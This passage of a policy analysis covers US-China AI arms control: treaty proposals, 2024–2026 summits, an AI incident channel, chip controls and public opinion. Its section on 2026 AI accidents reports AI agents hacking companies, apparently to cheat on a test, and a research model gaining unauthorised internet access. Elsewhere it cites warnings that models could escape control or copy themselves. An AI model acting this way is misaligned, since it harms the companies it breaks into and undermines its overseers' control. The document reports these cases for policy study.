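The five approaches leave honest states exposed in different ways.

| Approach | What an honest party risks | What a cheat could gain | Who judges unclear evidence | After a first suspected breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's ban | Lost AI benefits, exposed secrets, attack after a false alarm | A lead from a hidden project or a fast restart | The United States and China together | A reply within five days, then possible inspection and penalties |
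| Plan A | Published research that a secret project can use | Rivals' algorithms and the use of hidden chips | Each government, with public evidence | Negotiation, or destruction of exposed chips if the deal collapses |
| Warning signs | Slowing down while its rival hides similar signs | Extra development time | Expert panels | A slowdown or rising costs |
| Trade pressure | Lost trade after a mistaken accusation | A lead, minus the cost of lost trade | Mainly the government applying the pressure | Partial trade limits |
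| Sabotage | Attack on harmless work | A lead, if the rival fails to stop it | Each side's intelligence agencies | Possible covert attack |

MIRI's draft has the clearest procedure for handling accusations, but it has a serious gap. An accused party has five days to answer an inquiry. The Executive Council can then judge the dispute and approve a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site at short notice. Because the Council decides unanimously, either the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of itself or a finding that it had cheated. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence and decide whether to act under Article XII.

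The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this better because an accused state cannot block a challenge inspection alone. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. A two-member AI council could let an inspection proceed unless both members objected. Governments might still hesitate to request inspections. By 2025, no state had requested a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty in nearly three decades.

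The five-day deadline suits a short response window, but it is probably too little time to explain an unusual training record or trace missing chips. A state could preserve the records and admit inspectors within the five days, then give its full explanation by a later deadline. That would distinguish a state that needs more time from one that is destroying evidence.

Plan A relies more on negotiation. A critical post, also titled *AI 2040*, objects that the plan leaves the United States and China to settle disputes by bargaining power. The post argues that an agreement should narrow what the parties can bargain over, and cites the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes. But such a system depends heavily on its strongest members. In December 2019, the WTO's appeals body became unable to hear cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

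Public research would help outsiders judge disputes about declared projects. It would help less with an alleged secret data centre, because the evidence would probably come from spies or intercepted messages that the accuser did not want to reveal. A small panel of technical experts both sides had accepted in advance could examine such evidence privately. Its finding would not bind either government, but it would make a false accusation or denial more damaging to a government's standing with other countries.

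The response to a first suspected breach also needs to be reversible. For example, the parties could stop chip deliveries and withhold shared benefits for 30 days while inspectors visited the site, then restore both automatically unless the inspectors found a breach or the state refused them entry. A false alarm would deprive an honest state of a month's benefits. Because a cheating state might use the 30-day period to gain a month, the period would have to be much shorter than the time such a state needed for a decisive breakout.

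## What the United States and China have done so far

Neither government has adopted any of these proposals. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to the United States, they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. They had not agreed to limit or slow AI development.

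| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | How either could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing beyond the talks themselves | – |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons | No method |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Each can see whether the other turns up and answers |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions | No published method |

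### Geneva and Lima

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024, but issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry. The two governments held no second round before Joe Biden left office.

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had made this commitment in 2022, and American officials had been urging China to match it. The Lima statement was therefore a small change in China's public position.

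The commitment to keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control reveals little about either side's intentions, because neither government was known to want a machine to make those decisions. A state planning to race ahead in every other use of AI could have agreed to it without changing its plans. It is also nearly impossible for outsiders to verify, since the same order may go out over the same line whether a computer advised an officer or replaced one.

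### One agreement, two texts

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before the end of November. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, the American and Chinese governments announced new channels for consultation. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes the promise of these channels as uncertain.

The first AI dialogue of Trump's second term took place in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described it as part of the eighth round of the two countries' trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. Including AI in the trade talks gave it a place in meetings that both governments already wanted to hold, but also tied it to tariffs. If the trade truce collapses, the officials who are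 supposed to discuss AI incidents may stop meeting.

Each government then published its own account of what Trump and Xi had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents".

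"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind, so the American text does not refer specifically to systems that surpass human experts. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House also said both leaders had agreed to use the term. Neither the Chinese text nor Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses it. The disagreement is harmless here, but in a treaty, different words for the thing being limited would give each side an excuse to accuse the other of a breach.

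The two governments disagreed more seriously about the dialogue's purpose. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Two days after the State Council's announcement, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The spokesman described the talks with Washington as part of a stable relationship between the two countries.

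Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports that Trump intended to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail. Xi called for AI to remain "under human control". American trade representative Jamieson Greer said the Trump-Xi summit had produced no specific new developments on AI.

### Whether the talks and the channel are working

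It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. On October 8, a journalist asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman referred the question to the department in charge, according to a Wallstreetcn news item. On November 10, Bessent said that the coming Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. Two weeks later, the Chinese magazine Caixin published an article by Abiri (2026) with a caption that still described the next round as set for November. Trump and Xi discussed the subject in Shenzhen on November 19, and either government could count that as the exchange, though it would be a poor substitute for a meeting of specialists.

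The state of the incident channel is also uncertain. On November 10, Bessent described it as something the two countries were still establishing, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The public statements leave out most of what an official would need to know to use it:

- **What counts as an incident.** Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which events would be serious enough or what each side would tell the other.
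- **Who answers.** Two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.
- **How quickly a state must report, and what happens if it doesn't.** Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed both as questions for November.

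The Yuyuan Tantian post, reprinted in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, gives the fullest public picture of what Chinese participants wanted. People involved in the negotiations told its author that the two sides had very little time in September, so they left the specifics for the next round. They would first have to agree on which kinds of model behaviour counted as a serious loss of control. The post argues that an obligation to report needs some penalty behind it, not just a verbal promise. This would be more demanding than anything in the September texts.

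The two countries' defence ministries agreed on a telephone link in 2008, but such a link helps only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. China's defence ministry said the shootdown had not created the right atmosphere for a call. Washington sees such links as a way to manage a crisis, but Beijing has sometimes treated them as a favour it can withdraw during one. The September summit also produced a promise to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A rule that each side must answer within a set number of hours, whatever the state of relations, would address this problem better than new equipment.

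### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi agreed on November 19 to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had talked about superintelligence with great interest but had not tried to define it. The next day in Washington, he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to make AI safety rules together, Sputnik's Chinese service reported. He did not say what the rules would be.

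The most specific commitment concerns the armed forces. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two descriptions of it that Bessent gave in a television interview on November 20. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

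The first version would cover a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles automatically because no human could decide fast enough. The second would allow the gun, and probably also a swarm of drones that chooses its own targets after an officer launches it. Eight days later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

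Even so, the Shenzhen commitment goes further than the one in Lima. Both countries' armed forces have practical reasons to automate ordinary combat, so keeping humans involved could mean giving up some military advantage. But verification is again difficult, and it is harder for thousands of drones than for a few nuclear command posts. The commitment also does not limit how capable an AI system may become. Bessent said that the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement, so he evidently expected that competition to continue.

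Before the summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is a more modest part of the dialogue, but the closest to verification. If American and Chinese testers learned to run the same test and get the same result, they would have a common measure to use in a later agreement. This would require little trust, because they could compare methods without handing over models. Abiri proposes that the two sides also discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

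*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. The dialogue is a confidence-building measure, and its first test will be whether officials keep attending. Trump and Xi are next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Chips, smuggling and mixed signals

On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also covered data centres in other countries where Chinese companies rent computing power. Disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved after the meeting, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

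Beijing can't learn much about American intentions from the restrictions. A government that wanted to dominate AI would impose them, but a government that wanted mutual restraint and feared Chinese cheating might too, because fewer Chinese chips would mean more time to respond to a breach. But Bessent also said in the same interview that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official who read that would have reason to think that the restrictions were meant to preserve the American lead.

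The controls may also make a later agreement harder to verify. A cloud company can see how much computing power a Chinese customer rents and may notice a large training run. If the customer has to build its own data centre or buy smuggled chips, outsiders see less. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips they may buy, because China is trying to develop its own. He thought they were "probably many years behind". American manufacturers cannot trace the Chinese-made chips that replace theirs, or fit them with locks.

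Smuggling creates a worse version of the same problem, because nobody who has smuggled chips will want to declare them. Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang told a Senate hearing on December 3 that he now believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said Nvidia had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), and lawmakers signalled that they would continue to investigate.

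For an arms control negotiator, the number of smuggled chips matters more than who is to blame. The more chips have moved without records, the less even an honest Chinese declaration would prove. Beijing might not know the number either, since smugglers hide their trade from both governments. An amnesty for companies that declared smuggled chips at the start of an agreement would help, but Congress would probably find it hard to accept.

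Washington also accuses Chinese organisations of stealing frontier AI from American companies. Kratsios alleged "industrial-scale" campaigns in a memo before the May summit, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). If the accusation is right, China could keep catching up through theft even if an agreement stopped new training, so American negotiators would also want promises about theft.

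Trump's statements give Beijing little to rely on. On September 14, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November, he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On the day he met Xi, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). These positions are compatible if "minimum guardrails" means very little. If the Chinese government wanted a prohibition, it would have to wonder whether Trump would enforce it on American companies.

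China's complaints also go beyond chips. On the day of the new controls, a foreign ministry spokeswoman responded to an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. She objected to "closed and exclusive" circles and to dividing countries by ideology, Yicai (2026) reported. She also said the two governments were in contact about the summit, which went ahead three days later despite the declaration and the chip controls. Both sides seem to expect some hostile acts from each other and to discount them.

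### Chinese warnings about loss of control

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

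The idea had appeared in official Chinese documents before. In September 2024, a Chinese standards committee published a safety framework that listed, among future risks, AI systems that copy themselves, seek power and try to take control from humans. In January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI without safeguards to a car without reliable brakes. The *Qiushi* essay is more significant because Party officials read the journal to learn what their leaders consider important, which makes the essay harder to dismiss as a message written to persuade foreigners.

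The essay is still only weak evidence that Beijing would accept a prohibition. The Chinese Communist Party values control at home, so it has reasons to warn about uncontrolled AI whatever it thinks of a treaty, and it gives nothing up by publishing a warning. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, China's economic planning agency said in early November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Binding rules that slowed Chinese companies would be better evidence, particularly if they delayed a model that was ready for release.

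Chinese leaders could also believe every word of the essay and still race, if they did not expect Washington to hold back.

### The AI accidents of 2026

Accidents of the kind an agreement would have to withstand have already happened. In the case OpenAI disclosed on July 21, its agents hacked companies including Hugging Face, a site where developers from China and many other countries share AI models. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. By late September, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) had linked to a report of six more incidents of unexpected or concerning behaviour.

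OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the pause and the new safeguards. Frontier training runs no longer have live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

The second pause began five days before Trump and Xi ended their September summit and continued for almost a week afterwards. The best-known American AI company had paused its most important work because of an AI incident while the two leaders were agreeing on a channel for handling such incidents.

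Without OpenAI's explanations, a Chinese intelligence analyst would have seen software from an American company break into other companies' computers in July. It would have looked like a cyberattack, or a rehearsal for one, because an AI agent that steals data to cheat on a test uses much the same methods as a spy. If the agents had entered a Chinese company's systems, the Chinese government would have had to decide whether to believe that the American government knew nothing about it. In September, the same analyst might have noticed that a large data centre was using less power, which could have meant a fault, a safety pause, or a move of the work to a site that China didn't know about.

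American analysts would have the same difficulty with a Chinese accident, and probably less help from the company. OpenAI published its own account, and American journalists and former employees could question it. A Chinese company would be more likely to report privately to its government, which could decide whether to tell anyone else.

The two countries' domestic rules also set very different deadlines for reporting incidents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 generally gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Chinese rules from November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within about four hours. Neither set of rules requires anyone to notify the other country. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that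 his state could act before the federal government and build mutual trust with China. California cannot make treaties, but it could compare definitions and reporting forms with Chinese regulators.

Reporting an accident early would reduce a rival's suspicion of cheating. In the earlier example of quarterly reviews, one alarm raised that suspicion from 5% to about 68%. Suppose that 80% of honest governments would report an accident before their rival discovered it, but only 20% of cheating ones would. An early report would then lower suspicion to about 34%. These figures are invented, and the effect would disappear if cheating governments learned to report just as readily to give themselves a cover story. The report would therefore need details that investigators could check, such as logs showing what the agents did and when the company noticed.

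The United States and the Soviet Union handled a similar problem in a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. Each promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised event that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Officials could recognise such an event, but the American and Chinese governments have yet to decide whether an AI agent that leaves its test environment counts as an incident, or only one that does damage.

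### Would China cheat, and would America lock in its lead?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that Beijing would use arms control to cheat. On this view, an agreement is worse than none. The United States would obey it because it is a democracy whose press and courts expose violations, while China would secretly carry on with the restricted work. The National Institute for Public Policy argues along similar lines, drawing a comparison with Germany under the Versailles Treaty.

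In September 2015, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would use hacking to steal business secrets for its companies. The security firm FireEye found that Chinese intrusions fell sharply, though the fall had started in mid-2014, before the agreement. By late 2018, American officials were publicly saying that China was breaking the agreement. Relations had worsened by then, and the United States had begun a trade war. The agreement included no inspections or penalties, so China had little to lose by breaking it.

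That history supports a narrower conclusion than Dodge and Hochberg's. It shows that an unverified promise from Beijing may not last, but not how China would act under inspection. China has admitted international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention since the 1990s. The Soviet Union cheated massively on the germ weapons ban, which had no inspections, but destroyed 1,846 missiles under the INF Treaty, which had many.

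Supporters of an agreement still have to answer the harder part of the objection, which is that an AI inspection system might miss a hidden project, and the United States would find it harder to hide one than China would. In July, more than a thousand employees of American AI companies signed a public statement about the dangers of their work, and they probably would not all keep quiet about a secret data centre. If whistleblowers are one of the main safeguards, China gets more reassurance from them than the United States does, so American negotiators could reasonably ask for more physical inspection in return.

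China suspects that American proposals would freeze the race while the United States is ahead. Amodei gave Beijing some grounds for this suspicion in September, when he called for both pacing and tighter chip controls in the same essay. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an obvious precedent. It allowed five states, including China, to keep their nuclear weapons, while everyone else was to do without. The five promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith, but more than half a century later all of them still have nuclear weapons.

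One reply is that a prohibition would bind American companies first, because they are closest to building the forbidden systems. The leader would give up an advantage it was about to gain, while the follower would lose only the chance to catch up. If AI is about to start improving itself, the American lead might soon grow much larger, and China would do better to stop the race now. But if the race later resumed, the United States would still start ahead.

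A better reply would be for Washington to offer to relax some chip controls as inspectors confirm Chinese compliance, so that restraint brings China closer to equality instead of further from it. Dodge and Hochberg's supporters would object that China is likely to cheat and that this would give it the means to do so. They would have a point if China could move the chips freely, but chips kept at monitored sites would carry less risk.

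### What the public would accept

Polls regularly find that Americans want AI to develop more slowly or under stricter rules. Much of the difference between polls depends on who asked and how.

| Poll of American adults | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 2,444 | Support or oppose a pause on some AI research | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| Gallup and SCSP, 2025 | 3,128 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
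| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 2,000 | Several views on superhuman AI | 64% said nobody should build it until it is proven safe, or ever |

Rethink Priorities, a research group, gave respondents a fairly neutral description and found less support for a pause than YouGov had with other wordings. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, while SCSP, a think tank that promotes American competitiveness in technology, if anything leans the other way. This makes the large majority in SCSP's poll with Gallup more persuasive. But people can favour "rules" without wanting to give anything up, and respondents may have imagined very different amounts of delay.

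None of these questions told people what China would do, though an international agreement depends on it. Suppose that 30% of Americans want a slowdown whatever China does, 40% want one only if China slows down too, and 30% don't want one at all. A poll that didn't mention China could find anything from 30% to 70% support, depending on what the middle group assumed. The result would not show how many people would support a unilateral slowdown, or how many would abandon a joint one after a report that China was cheating. Pollsters could find out by randomly assigning respondents to three versions of the same question, in which China slows down under inspection, promises to slow down without inspection, or continues at full speed.

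In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, asked about 1,000 Americans to choose between a careful, controlled approach to AI and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. TIME reported that three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. The question described that approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so people who feared China had a reason to choose it. Half of the voters polled also wanted the United States to use its lead to stop other countries from building powerful AI, which is far from mutual restraint.

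In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe told 2,000 American adults about an AI arms race with China. Some then read a nationalist argument, and others a warning about war. The survey asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI to stay ahead of China, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race. People tended to agree with both. Like the Trump administration and Amodei, many Americans apparently see no conflict between the two, but an agreement that limited American AI would force a choice between them.

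Chinese opinion is harder to measure, partly because people may be careful about what they tell a pollster. In a 2024 Ipsos survey cited in Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025), 83% of Chinese respondents thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos surveyed people online, and its Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. Someone who likes AI products such as translation apps could still want to ban superintelligence, so the 44-point gap probably exaggerates how much the two publics would disagree about a treaty.

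Evidence about elites consists mostly of statements and interviews. In Chinese policy circles, Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism about a slowdown but no settled opposition. In March 2024, leading Chinese computer scientists, including Andrew Yao, met Western colleagues in Beijing and signed a joint statement on red lines, including one that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. People who sign such statements are unlikely to be typical of elites. Participants in RAND's crisis exercises were more divided.

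Public support would help an American president sign an agreement, but it would not be enough to ratify a treaty. Ratification takes two thirds of the senators who vote, or 67 if all 100 do, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. In October 1999, the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a treaty banning all nuclear tests, although about 80% of Americans supported it in polls. Most voters didn't care enough about the treaty to punish a senator for opposing it, and opponents argued that it could not be verified.

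A president could avoid a Senate vote by making a political agreement, as Obama did with Iran, but the next president could leave it just as easily. In China, the standing committee of the national legislature ratifies treaties and follows the party leadership, so public opinion would matter mainly as something for the leaders to manage. The vote would be harder to win in Washington, where a senator who opposed an AI treaty would probably tell voters that China was going to cheat. Polls that don't mention cheating can't show how many voters would still want the treaty after hearing that argument.
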